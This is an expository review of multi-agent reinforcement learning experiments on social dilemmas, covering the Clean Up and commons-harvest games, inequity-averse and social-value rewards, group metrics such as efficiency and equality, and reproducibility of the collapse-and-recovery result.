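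The agents only partly converged on one colour. Once about 58% of the plants were the same colour, an individual no longer gained by planting more, and each left the rest of the work to others. In a long run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, two of the smaller groups eventually gave up their own favourite colour and planted red, the favourite of the largest group.

To test brightness, Köster and colleagues used four groups of six, so that no colour had majority support. A computer stores a colour as three numbers, for red, green and blue. These added up to 200 for every berry colour except one, whose total the researchers raised to 450. Whichever colour they brightened became the most common. The agents' networks begin by computing weighted sums of these numbers, which gives brighter berries an early advantage. After that, faster ripening rewards agents that adopt the same colour.

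Köster and colleagues relate the result to Schelling's idea of a focal point, an option that people choose because it stands out. But the advantage depends on how the program encodes colour. If it stored bright colours as small numbers and dark ones as large numbers, the agents might well choose the dull berries. Inverting the colours would easily test this. In their other experiments, the researchers avoided the problem by balancing the colour values or varying something unrelated to colour.

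Observations can also include social information. An agent in Allelopathic Harvest takes on the colour it last planted, so nearby agents can see which colour it supports. The agents in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) see how their contribution compares with the group average, so reputation can affect their behaviour. Both designs assume that contributions are public, which is more realistic for maintaining a village irrigation ditch than for paying taxes.

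### Episodes, learning and memory

A Clean Up episode lasts 1,000 steps, and then the river and the orchard reset, so no group inherits damage from an earlier one. The fixed length also gives an agent that can keep track of time no reason to clean in the last few steps. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses worlds where episodes last at least 1,000 steps and then end at random, so agents cannot count down to the end.

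The learning algorithm represents how people learn, but it also determines whether the agents learn at all. Johanson and colleagues compared two algorithms in Fruit Market. Both are actor-critic methods, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates future reward. With V-MPO, the newer one, agents traded consistently. With A2C, they never learned to trade, and half of the 16 agents never did better than −970 per episode, the score of an agent that stands still and starves. Earlier studies of social dilemmas had relied on A2C. A researcher who used it here might have concluded that self-interested farmers do not trade, when the actual problem was that agents had failed to learn how to pick fruit.

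An agent's memory limits how it can respond to what other agents did earlier. Many of these agents have an LSTM, a network component that carries information from one step to the next. Without memory, an agent cannot repay a favour that is no longer in view, and it can tell other agents apart only by how they look, which matters for models of discrimination.

The discount factor has to fit the length of a step. Köster and colleagues used 0.99 in episodes of 8,000 steps, so a berry 100 steps away counts 37% as much as one now, and rewards more than 500 steps away make up less than 1% of the total weight. An agent that replants the field early in an episode therefore gives almost no weight to most of the harvests that follow. This could be one reason planting stopped at 58%, and training with a higher discount factor would test this. In an economic model, where one step may be a whole period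 in which a household decides how much to work and spend, 0.99 would describe a very patient household.

### Separate or shared networks

Johanson, Köster, Garbus and their colleagues all trained agents independently, each with its own network, so lasting differences can develop between them. For example, an agent in Fruit Market can become a merchant while its neighbours stay farmers. The computation required grows with the population.

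Economists who simulate many households often train a single network for all of them. *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga, 2025) does this for 20 households in a standard macroeconomic model. The households can still behave differently, because the network's input includes each household's productivity and the network can learn a different response for each value, but two households with identical inputs will act identically. Gabriele and colleagues suggest interpreting the shared network as a stylised form of social learning, since a discovery by one household is immediately available to the others. That is reasonable for a savings habit that spreads through a population, but in a study of how a convention spreads, sharing a network would assume much of what the study is meant to explain.

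Some designs fall in between. Madhushani and colleagues had their agents play half of their episodes against copies of themselves and half against others, because playing only against copies distorts the incentives. In one variant, Köster and colleagues drew 24 players at random from 12 networks, so that the majority taste changed from episode to episode. The agents' conventions changed slowly, over many episodes, although the agents could have learned to adopt whichever colour the current majority preferred.

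### Rewards that make a behaviour easier to find

In Fruit Market, a player that has not eaten for 30 steps incurs a small penalty of 1 per step until it eats. Trained agents almost never incur this penalty, but when Johanson and colleagues set it to zero, virtually all trade disappeared. Apple Farmers then spent most of their time waiting at banana trees and ate what they picked almost at once, so they had nothing to offer. With the penalty in place, they carried spare apples to avoid hunger and could make a trade by chance. Trade also appeared without the penalty, though later, when the researchers made it impossible for farmers to pick the fruit they liked best.

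The hunger penalty is defined without reference to trade, so it is not an instruction to trade. But the agents did not discover trade from differences in skill and taste alone, and a summary of the study that left out the penalty would be misleading.

### Inequity aversion

Other rewards bear directly on how agents treat each other. Selfish agents in Clean Up rarely clean, and researchers who want cooperation usually add a term to the reward. At one extreme, every agent receives the average of everyone's rewards, as in one of the baselines in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026). Hughes and colleagues object that a shared reward assumes away the question of why an individual would be altruistic. They turned instead to a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 for people who dislike unequal outcomes:

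$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i$$

$$B_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\, r_j > r_i} (r_j - r_i), \qquad A_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\, r_j < r_i} (r_i - r_j)$$

Here $r_i$ is what agent $i$ earns from the world and $N$ is the number of agents. $B_i$ adds up how far the agent is behind everyone who earned more, $A_i$ adds up how far it is ahead of everyone who earned less, and both are divided by the number of other agents. $\alpha_i$ is the weight on being behind and $\beta_i$ the weight on being ahead. Hughes and colleagues describe the two as simple models of envy and guilt.

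Suppose that Ana has eaten 6 apples, Ben 3 and Cleo, who has been cleaning, none. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, and $N-1 = 2$, their utilities are:

| | Apples | Loss from being behind | Loss from being ahead | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 0 | 0.25 × (3 + 6) = 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Ben | 3 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0.5 × (6 + 3) = 4.5 | 0 | −4.5 |

As long as Ana stays ahead of Ben and Cleo, guilt reduces the utility she gets from one more apple for herself to 0.5, and she gains 0.25 from each apple that goes to either of them. If she can produce three apples for the others in the time it takes her to eat one, she does better by cleaning.

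Envy alone can give Cleo a reason to fine Ana. If guilt (β) is set to zero and Cleo imposes the fine, her reward drops to −1 and Ana's to −44. Cleo is then behind only Ben, by 4, and her utility rises from −4.5 to −3. She is therefore willing to accept the lower reward, even though the river stays as dirty as before. If β were 0.5, the same fine would leave her utility at −13.75, because she would be 43 ahead of Ana.

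Agents in a Markov game rarely earn something at the same moment, so Hughes and colleagues replaced the rewards in the two comparison terms with a running total that fades over time:

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

The factor λ controls how fast earlier earnings fade. Every agent can see everyone's running total. A gap between the totals reduces an agent's reward at each step until the gap fades, so the penalties can add up even when the weight is small. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

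The experiments matched the arithmetic. When all five agents in Clean Up disliked being ahead, two of them cleaned regularly and the group ate far more. Disliking being behind did not help in Clean Up, but it was the more useful of the two in Harvest, where apples grow back faster if agents leave others nearby. A single envious agent among five could stop the overharvesting by fining whoever took too much, though the fines wasted much of what the group gained. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the added rewards. They conclude that inequity aversion works as an early warning, because the agent loses reward immediately for damage that would otherwise show up much later.

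For the prisoner's dilemma, the effect of guilt can be calculated from the payoffs without any training. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) gives a threshold of $(T-R)/(T-S)$ for the guilt parameter β, above which a player who expects the other to cooperate prefers to cooperate too. In the donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 + 1), or 0.25. A modeller who sets β to 0.5 in that game has therefore made mutual cooperation an equilibrium before training starts, and training can only show whether the agents find it.

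Cooperation in Clean Up is also poor evidence that people dislike inequality, because quite different rewards lead agents to cooperate. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior* lists several, including a reward for being about as "nice" as the other players and one for having a large effect on what they do next.

### Social value orientation

Social psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much weight a person gives to their own outcome and to other people's. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle. If $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the others, the current angle and the agent's utility are

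$$\theta = \arctan\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}, \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\lvert\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta\rvert$$

where $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$ is the angle the agent aims for and $w$ is a weight. An individualist aims for 0°, an agent that wants equal rewards for 45°, and an altruist for 90°. Ana has 6 apples and the others have 1.5 on average, which gives an angle of 14°.

Madhushani and colleagues use the same name for a simpler formula, $r_i\cos\theta + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta$. The two formulas are not equivalent, so a paper that reports only an angle does not fully specify the reward. If everyone's harvest doubles, Ana's angle is still 14°, and the penalty in the first formula does not change. In the second formula, the part of her utility that comes from the others doubles, as does the part that comes from her own harvest.

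McKee and colleagues compared uniform populations, in which every agent had the same angle, with mixed ones. Each population had 30 agents, and five at a time played Clean Up or a variant of Harvest. Average group returns were:

| Average angle | Clean Up, uniform | Clean Up, mixed | Harvest, uniform | Harvest, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1 | 6 | 666 | 764 |
| 75° | not run | 1,939 | not run | 1,168 |
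| 90° | 564 | not run | 1,553 | not run |

The mixed population with an average of 75° did by far the best in Clean Up, while uniform altruists did best in Harvest. But the study tested uniform and mixed populations with the same average only at 45°, where both failed in Clean Up and the difference in Harvest was small compared with the variation between populations. The success at 75° may therefore come from the average rather than the mixture. Testing a uniform population at 75° would have shown which. It is clearer that the altruists' rewards went mostly to a few agents, since some agents had to eat even when all of them wanted the others to.

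Madhushani and colleagues extended the work to worlds based on three payoff matrices, training a selfish agent against partners with different orientations. In two of the worlds, the best choice depends on what the partner does, and the agent learned to adapt to its partner. In the third, based on the prisoner's dilemma, it learned to play the same way against every partner. Defection is dominant in that matrix, so the agent had little reason to tell partners apart.

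### Preferences without access to others' rewards

All of these formulas use the other agents' rewards as inputs. A simulation can provide those numbers, but people cannot see how much someone else enjoys an apple. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed agents' access to each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. It then applies the same prediction to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place, and uses this estimate in an ordinary social preference.

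This was enough for cooperation in three games, including Clean Up, where ordinary selfish learners rarely cleaned. How the agents shared the work depended on their preference. In the most productive group, agents had access to true rewards and were purely benevolent, meaning each gained when the others did well. This group gathered about 1,530 apples per episode, but its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. A group with inequity aversion and estimated rewards gathered about 12% less, but its five agents split both the cleaning and the apples roughly equally.

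Surprisingly, that group also did better than inequity-averse agents with access to true rewards. However, the agents with estimates also took into account what another agent could expect to earn in future, and this forecast may explain much of their advantage. Without it, an agent that has just cleaned looks poor, although apples are about to grow for it. But when agents could see only a 15 × 15 window, cooperation collapsed among inequity-averse agents that used the forecast, and leaving the forecast out partly restored it.

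The method still gives each agent the others' observations and actions during training, which is more information than people get, and in the main experiments all agents have the same tastes. When two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the other three did, the group kept cooperating, but those two ate about as many apples as the others. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) addresses the related problem that equal rewards may not be fair when agents' situations differ.

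### A specification table

The entries below describe Clean Up with inequity-averse agents. Someone building a different world can replace each row with their own, ideally before the first training run.

| Choice | Assumption about people | Outcome it could force | Variant to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map: river far from the apples | They cannot work and consume in the same place | A split into cleaners and eaters | Move the river; swap starting positions |
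| Resource: no apples above a waste threshold | Neglect brings collapse, not gradual decline | Starvation if nobody happens to clean early on | Start with a clean river |
| Actions: eat, clean, fine | They can punish, but cannot steal, pay or give | Order that rests on fines | Remove fines; let agents hand over apples |
| View: nearby squares and everyone's recent earnings | They know what others earn | Accurate envy and guilt | Hide the earnings or add errors |
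| Episode: 1,000 steps, then a reset | They inherit no damage and can foresee the end | No cleaning near the end | End at random; keep the river as it was |
| Algorithm: one actor-critic method | They learn slowly, by trial and error | "Selfishness" that is only a failure to learn | Train a second algorithm in the same world |
| Memory: an LSTM | They can remember what others did | Reciprocity, or none if memory is too short | Remove the memory |
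| Discount factor: 0.99 per step | They hardly value anything 500 steps away | Too little investment in the resource | Try 0.95 and 0.999 |
| Networks: one per agent | They learn only from their own experience | Permanent specialists | Share one network, with and without identity labels |
| Reward: apples minus envy and guilt | They dislike inequality, all to the same degree | Cooperation | Set α and β to zero in turn; mix the weights |

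## Training and measuring a society that shares a resource

In the commons study by Perolat and colleagues, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects and nothing for anything else. The reward includes no envy, guilt or altruism, so the group's behaviour must come from the environment and the agents' learning. The researchers examine whether twelve agents that each learn to collect more apples will leave enough for the supply to regrow.

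### The orchard and its twelve learners

The world is a grid with apples on some of its squares. After an agent has picked an apple, a new one can grow in the same place. The chance of this at each step depends on how many apples are still standing within two squares:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
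| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

A patch that the agents have stripped stays bare until the episode ends and the world resets.

Suppose five apples grow in the shape of a plus, far from any others, so that each is within two squares of the other four. An agent that leaves three uneaten and eats every new one has two empty sites, each with a 0.05 chance of regrowth per step, so it collects about 100 apples in 1,000 steps. If it leaves only one uneaten, it collects about 40. If it eats all five at once, none grow back and it gets 5.

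An agent benefits from restraint only if it also gets the later apples. The agents discount future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. For an agent alone at the patch, a steady 0.1 apples per step has a discounted value of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 (ignoring the end of the episode), while eating the patch's three apples right away is worth about 3. If the agent had to share the new growth equally with eleven others, its portion would be worth about 0.83, so eating the three right away would be better.

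As in Gathering, agents can fire a beam at each other, and a hit earns no reward in itself. Here the beam is five squares wide, and a single hit removes the target for 25 steps. The shooter loses some time chasing and aiming. In similar experiments with people, participants could pay a fee to fine each other. Perolat and colleagues argue that their beam is more realistic because it affects what happens in the game, not just the scores.

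All twelve agents are independent deep Q-learners, each with a small network of two hidden layers. An agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to each side. It appears blue in its own view and all other agents appear red, so it cannot single out a particular rival for retaliation. It also has no memory of earlier steps. At first it acts at random, and the share of random actions gradually falls to 10%.

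Before training the group, the researchers put one agent alone on a small map where a player acting at random sometimes eats all the apples. The agent learned a nearly optimal route that gave the apples time to grow back. Deep Q-learning can therefore find a sustainable way to harvest when one agent gets all the benefit, at least on a small map.

### Four measures of the group

Perolat and colleagues followed the group with four measures. For $N$ agents in an episode of $T$ steps, where $R^i$ is the return of agent $i$:

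$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} R^i, \qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lvert R^i - R^j\rvert}{2N\sum_{i} R^i}$$

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} t^i, \qquad P = N - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} d^i$$

- Efficiency ($U$) is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- Equality ($E$) is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 when all returns are the same.
- Sustainability ($S$) is the average time at which agents collect their apples, with $t^i$ the average for agent $i$. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500, and a rush at the start gives much less.
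- Peace ($P$) is the average number of agents in play, where $d^i$ is the number of steps that agent $i$ spends removed.

If four agents have returns of 10, 10, 10 and 70, the three lower returns each differ from the highest by 60 and do not differ from each other. The formula counts every pair twice, so the differences add up to 6 × 60 = 360. The total return is 100, so the denominator is 2 × 4 × 100 = 800. Equality is therefore 1 − 360/800 = 0.55.

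Returns of 1, 1, 1 and 7 also give 0.55, so equality has to be read together with efficiency. Its lowest possible value is 1/*N* rather than zero. If one agent takes everything, equality is 0.25 in a group of four and 0.08 in a group of twelve. Equality also depends on whether the modeller calculates it for each episode or from totals over many episodes. If the four agents took turns earning the 70, equality would be 0.55 in every episode, but after four episodes each agent would have 100, and equality calculated from those totals would be 1.

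Later papers define some of these measures differently, so readers have to check the formulas before comparing numbers between papers. Perolat and colleagues describe efficiency as an average over players, but their formula divides by the number of steps. If twelve agents collect 100 apples each in 1,000 steps, the formula gives 1.2. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) divides by the number of players and would report 100. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) reports peace as a share, so nine of twelve agents in play gives 0.75, compared with 9 under the original definition.

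A single agent's return is much less informative. If it drops by half, the agent may have become worse at finding apples, it may have spent half the episode removed, or the group may have run out of apples. The peace metric distinguishes removal from the other two causes, and the sustainability metric helps to identify a shortage of apples. Two groups can also harvest the same amount in very different ways, as Perolat and colleagues found within a single training run.

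Even with one learner, reward can be a poor guide to how good an algorithm is. *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues, 2025) compared eight algorithms that chose lockdown and vaccination dates for a simulated community of 1,000 people. In one scenario, the algorithm with the highest average reward had visited only 11% of the possible situations during training, and it came second in a combined ranking. But that ranking adds up places on five measures, two based on reward and two on how widely the algorithm explored. A modeller who cares about an outcome such as hospital admissions would do better to report those separately.

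### Plenty, collapse and recovery

On a large open map, the group went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naïvety, tragedy and maturity. The map has too many apples for one agent to eat, but several agents can easily eat them all.

For about the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. The agents wandered and ate what they found, and the harvest was close to its peak. Peace rose steadily. The researchers attribute this to agents seeing no benefit in the beam and learning not to use it. Part of the rise would have happened anyway, because an agent that acts entirely at random fires on one step in eight, while an agent that takes only 10% of its actions at random, and never chooses to fire, fires on one step in 80. Measuring peace with random actions switched off would show how much of the rise was learned.

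From about episode 900, the agents were good enough at finding dense patches of apples to strip them before the patches could recover. About 500 steps into an episode, every apple was gone and no more could grow. All of the agents earned less as a result, and at the lowest point the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when its members moved at random.

The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500. Agents learned that when apples were scarce, they could hit a rival and eat what it would have taken. They then started firing when apples were less scarce, and later even when there were plenty. Peace fell, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels. The harvest alone would therefore suggest a return to the peaceful early period, even though agents were now constantly knocking each other out.

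Removing agents protects the apples because fewer agents are harvesting at any moment. The average number of absent agents is the number of hits per step times 25, so one hit every five steps keeps an average of five of the twelve agents out of the orchard. Each agent fires to get more apples for itself, and the reduced harvesting is a side effect.

When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam and trained the agents again, sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended. This is good evidence that the beam was necessary for the recovery on this map, but it doesn't show whether it matters which agents get hit. To find out, a modeller could disable the beam and remove agents at random, at the same rate as in the original run. If the orchard recovered just as well, the smaller number of harvesters would be enough to explain the original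 recovery.

Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial and error may be "a powerful mechanism for promoting sustainable use of the commons". This is true of their agents in a narrow sense, since nobody told them when to fire. But the agents did not learn restraint towards each other, and they had few other ways to solve the problem. The researchers point out that the agents cannot bargain, build consensus or appeal to an official. Firing the beam is the only action designed to affect another agent directly.

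### Giving one agent the beam

An owner has a reason to look after a resource because the future harvest is theirs alone. Perolat and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to create this situation by keeping the others away. They again used the open map, which has no inner walls, and let only one of the twelve agents fire.

That agent learned to hold a territory. In one typical episode, it kept the others out of the lower left corner. Across runs with different seeds, the agents with the beam moved around less of the map than the other eleven and collected more apples. The others generally used up the apples outside the territory, while the owner kept a healthy stock inside it. The researchers measured the range and the returns but did not report how many apples were inside and outside, so the evidence that the owner managed the apples better is weaker than the evidence that it kept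 others out.

They say they "had to provide it with an advantage" to make exclusion possible. The experiment therefore shows what an agent with a monopoly on force may learn to do with it, but can't explain how one member of a group comes to have that monopoly. The map had no borders, and apples earned the same reward wherever agents picked them. People in laboratory versions of the game have also divided the resource into territories.

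### Walls and unequal returns

In the last experiment, all twelve agents had the beam again, and the researchers changed the map. They compared four versions:

- In the basic version, walls enclose four regions, each with a single entrance.
- In the unequal version, the regions also have one entrance each, but the apples in the top left region are closer together and so grow back faster.
- In the porous version, each region has two additional entrances.
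- In the open version, the inner walls are gone.

The basic, porous and open versions have the same apples in the same places, so differences in their results must come from the walls. Returns were less equal where a region had only one entrance. An agent standing at that entrance can hit anyone who tries to come in, whereas an agent in a region with three entrances has to watch all of them.

A low equality score doesn't show whether the same agent wins every time, so the researchers picked the agent with the best returns in the first 1,000 episodes and followed it through the rest of training. On the basic map, its advantage lasted a long time but eventually faded. On the unequal map, the other agents never caught up. On the porous and open maps, the agent that learned first gained no such advantage.

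The difference probably arises because latecomers on the basic map can take over another region that is just as good, while the unequal map has only one rich region. Perolat and colleagues don't report how many runs followed each course, so the evidence for the contrast between a temporary and a lasting lead is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the walls on equality. The group can remain unequal even when a lead fades. If four of the twelve agents each held one region and took a quarter of the harvest, equality would be only 0.33, even if the four changed from one episode to the next.

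Walls also slow movement between regions, which could make returns unequal even if no agent defends a region. The researchers could have tested this by keeping the walls and disabling the beam.

### What the agents learned and what they were given

The three experiments supplied different things, and a summary such as "agents invented private property" would hide them.

| Experiment | Supplied by the researchers | Learned by the agents |
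|---|---|---|
| Open map, everyone has the beam | A beam that removes a rival for 25 steps at no direct cost | To harvest quickly, then to fire in scarcity and later in plenty |
| Open map, one agent has the beam | The same beam and a monopoly on using it | To stay in one area, keep others out and preserve the apples there |
| Walled maps, everyone has the beam | The beam, the walls, the number of entrances and the richer region | To exclude others where a region is easy to defend |

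In all three, it matters that shooting carries no direct penalty. In real life, guarding a fishing ground or a pasture is expensive, and the people kept out may fight back or return with friends. Here the shooter loses a few steps, and the target comes back later, unharmed and with no memory of who fired. A modeller could subtract a small amount of reward from the shooter for each shot and raise this penalty until the territories disappear. The size of the penalty needed would show how much the result depends on exclusion being easy.

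### Two beams and two episode lengths

Perolat and colleagues give two values for two of the settings, so anyone repeating the study has to choose between them. The beam is 10 squares long in their report of the three phases and 20 squares long in the appendix. They say that an episode lasts 1,000 steps, but mention a 1,100-step episode when describing the collapse. The conference version has the same two episode lengths.

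The beam is the more serious problem. It is five squares wide, so it covers 50 squares if it is 10 long and 100 if it is 20 long. An agent sees 20 squares ahead, so the long beam reaches as far as the agent can see and the short one reaches half as far. The long beam should make a territory easier to defend, and agents might discover its use sooner. The episode length affects the measures directly, because a steady harvest gives a sustainability of about 500 in 1,000 steps and 550 in 1,100. The longer episode also gives agents that have stripped the orchard another 100 steps with nothing to eat.

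The paper also leaves out the learning rate and the number of steps over which random actions become rarer. A failed repetition would therefore be hard to interpret, because either a fragile original result or a difference in settings could explain it. The practical answer is to run all four combinations of beam and episode length with several seeds each and report which findings hold in all of them.

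### Rebuilding the game

Other researchers and programmers have rebuilt the game, usually as Harvest or Commons Harvest, and have settled these questions in their own ways. The version in Ecosyste.ms' *CPR appropriation* (2022), an entry in a directory of open-source software, calculates all four measures. By default, it has a beam of 10 squares and episodes of 1,000 steps, and each episode starts with a 5% chance of an apple appearing, whereas the original has a fixed layout. GitHub's *commons game* replaces the learning algorithm with double deep Q-learning, a later variant, and uses a network designed for images.

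Wu and several others built on the code for *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* (listed on Ecosyste.ms). The developers wrote the code to reproduce environments that DeepMind had not released at the time, and now recommend Melting Pot instead.

Apples regrow more slowly in the *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) version. The chance of regrowth per step is 0.025 with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two and 0.001 with one. In the plus-shaped patch, an agent that leaves three apples gets about 50 new ones per 1,000 steps, half as many as in the original. If it leaves only one, it gets about 4 instead of 40. An overharvested patch is therefore much less likely to recover within an episode.

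Melting Pot also includes maps with rooms. In one, a single agent can defend a room, while another requires two agents that can rely on each other to guard both entrances and not eat too much. In the two-agent version, an agent that is hit never reappears inside the room, which makes it even easier to keep others out. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes capturing a room as the solution to the single-entrance map, because an agent that controls the entrance has a reason not to overharvest. By then, the designers expected this behaviour, which Perolat and colleagues had earlier reported as a discovery.

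*Melting Pot 2.0* notes that agents could in principle share a room by taking turns, which would give the same harvest as exclusion with less inequality, but its developers had never seen agents learn this without help. The score is the average return, so it would not reward turn-taking more than exclusion.

### Does the recovery return?

The collapse has proved easier to reproduce than the recovery. Caftory and colleagues report reproducing the original pattern with deep Q-learning, but they show only one run. They then trained selfish agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that improves the policy in small steps from recent experience. These agents stripped the orchard and never recovered, even with prolonged training and different settings.

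Wu's selfish agents are a closer comparison, because they also used deep Q-learning. Wu trained ten agents for 10,000 episodes and repeated this ten times. The average return peaked early at about 67 apples per agent, then fell to about 50. Sustainability dropped from about 480 to 260 as agents went from harvesting steadily to finishing most of the apples early. Wu describes the three phases as established background but reports no recovery in these runs. Perolat and colleagues' agents started recovering in a fraction of the time these runs lasted.

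*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the Melting Pot versions to run much faster. Seven selfish PPO agents had returns of 67 on the open map, 71 with single-entrance rooms and 69 with rooms that need two defenders. They left fewer than two apples on average. When every agent received the group's total reward, the returns rose to 420, 338 and 342. Defensible rooms were therefore not enough to stop selfish agents from depleting the apples.

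An earlier result supports the same conclusion. Hughes and colleagues replaced the removal beam with fines and found that five ordinary selfish agents failed to reach a good outcome for the group. A fined agent can keep eating, so fines cannot reduce the demand on the orchard the way removal does.

| Study | Selfish learners | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | 12, deep Q-learning | Collapse, then recovery through removal |
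| Hughes and colleagues | 5, actor-critic, fines instead of removal | Poor group harvest |
| Guo and colleagues | 7, PPO, slower regrowth | Depletion on all three maps |
| Caftory and colleagues | Deep Q-learning, one run | Collapse, then recovery |
| Caftory and colleagues | PPO | Collapse without recovery |
| Wu | 10, deep Q-learning, ten runs | Decline without recovery |

Caftory and colleagues suggest that the algorithm explains the difference. Deep Q-learning stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly, whereas PPO learns from what the agents have just done. Once all the agents overharvest, their recent experience contains little else. This may be part of the explanation, but Wu's agents did not recover with deep Q-learning either. They also differed from the original agents in several other ways. For example, they saw only five squares in each direction, so they had less warning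 of a rival and perhaps less use for a beam. Giving them the original field of view would be an easy way to test whether this mattered.

So far, selfish learners tend to exhaust this resource, and agents who can remove each other sometimes recover afterward. It is too early to conclude that a third phase follows naturally from the first two.

### Recovery without removal

Later studies also preserved the apples with less conflict, though each added something to the reward. Wu had agents rate each other's reputations. An observer lowers its rating of an agent that eats one of the last two apples in view, and raises its rating of an agent that stands next to such an apple and leaves it. Wu added each agent's average reputation to its reward. Returns rose above 110 apples per agent, sustainability improved, and agents removed each other less often than in the selfish group.

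The agents were rewarded for leaving the last apples, which comes close to prescribing restraint, so Wu overstates the result in writing that they learned cooperative strategies without anyone prescribing them. A more informative result is that when gossip spread opinions to the whole population, the harvest was highest but equality was lowest. Wu suggests that everyone then targets any agent with a bad reputation, leaving it little chance to recover.

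Guo and colleagues had agents exchange part of their rewards. Walls had made no difference to selfish agents, but they raised the return when each agent valued an apple eaten by another at a quarter of one it ate itself. The return rose to 191 with single-entrance rooms and 136 with two-entrance rooms, but hardly changed on the open map, at 70.

Caftory and colleagues used the group measures as training goals. They trained a shared model to predict which behaviour would lead to a better score and rewarded the agents accordingly. When the goal was efficiency alone, one of their two methods produced a good harvest, but equality steadily declined. When the goal was efficiency multiplied by equality, equality stayed high and the harvest did not suffer. Once agents are trained to improve a measure, their scores on it no longer show what they would have done on their own.

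Using language models instead of trial-and-error learning has not solved the problem either. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), teams of language models played a version of Harvest with hidden rules about tools, rewards and regrowth. They worked out many of the rules and often did better after the first attempt, but every team eventually used up the apples.

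## Checking learned behaviour against game theory and solved models

The four measures in the commons study describe what the group did, but not whether any agent could have received a higher reward by acting differently. A modeller cannot determine this from the weights of a neural network, but can use the trained agents to estimate the payoffs they face. The modeller can also test the learning method on a model whose solution is already known.

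### Recovering a game from trained agents

Leibo and colleagues extracted a two-by-two matrix from Gathering. With twelve agents and two options each, a full table would need 4,096 cells. Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram instead, which is much smaller because it assumes that a player's payoff depends only on its own choice and on how many others make each choice. The procedure has four steps:

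1. Stop training and freeze the policies.
2. Sort them into two types, such as agents that fire the beam and agents that don't.
3. Put together groups with every possible mix of the two types and let them play.
4. Plot the average return of each type against the number of other players who abstain from firing.

The numbers below are invented, for a group of four:

| Others who abstain | Return from firing | Return from abstaining |
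|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 30 | 16 |
| 2 | 40 | 14 |
| 3 | 50 | 12 |

Firing is better in every row, so it is the dominant strategy. In the only equilibrium, all four agents fire and earn 20 each. The group would do best if two agents abstained. The two shooters would then earn 40 each and the abstainers 16 each, an average of 28.

In such a diagram, an agent's gain from switching is the difference between its payoffs before and after the switch. In a group with one abstainer and three shooters, the abstainer earns 18 and each shooter earns 30. If the abstainer starts firing, no abstainers are left and it earns 20, so it gains 2. It is easy to misread the gain as 12 by comparing the abstainer with a shooter in the original group.

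### The game in the commons

After 3,000 training episodes, when the apple harvest was recovering, shooters earned more than abstainers in every mix of the two. Perolat and colleagues conclude that firing was the dominant strategy and that the equilibrium had no abstainers. The group's average return, however, was highest with seven abstainers, which would leave five shooters if these groups had twelve members, as in the study's other experiments. Removing some agents protects the apples, but the group would have collected more with fewer shooters than at the equilibrium.

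It is unclear whether the diagram's count of abstainers includes the agent itself. Perolat and colleagues define the abstainers' curve by the number of *other* abstainers, as in the table above, but also describe its right-hand end as a group in which everyone abstains. If the count includes the agent, readers have to compare points one place apart, and firing might then not be dominant where the curves are close together.

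The game's payoffs also changed during training. After 500 episodes, while apples were still plentiful, shooters and abstainers both earned less when another player abstained instead of firing. After 3,000 episodes, in groups with more than five abstainers, one more abstainer raised the returns of the remaining shooters and lowered those of the other abstainers. A likely reason is that shooters were hit less often, while abstainers had to share the apples with more active harvesters.

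Only the agents' policies had changed between the two points, not the rules of the commons. The payoffs of "firing" and "abstaining" therefore depend on how well the agents have learned to do each, so a payoff matrix extracted at one point in training may not describe the incentives at an earlier point.

### Two types out of many

The analyst chooses the two types. In their appendix, Perolat and colleagues also divide agents by speed, discount factor (0.99 or 0.9) and network size. An agent can't choose the size of its network, so an equilibrium in that diagram concerns a designer's choice. The division by firing is also complicated, because the appendix describes the two groups as players with and without the *ability* to tag, and an agent that never had a beam may harvest differently from one that has a beam and doesn't use it.

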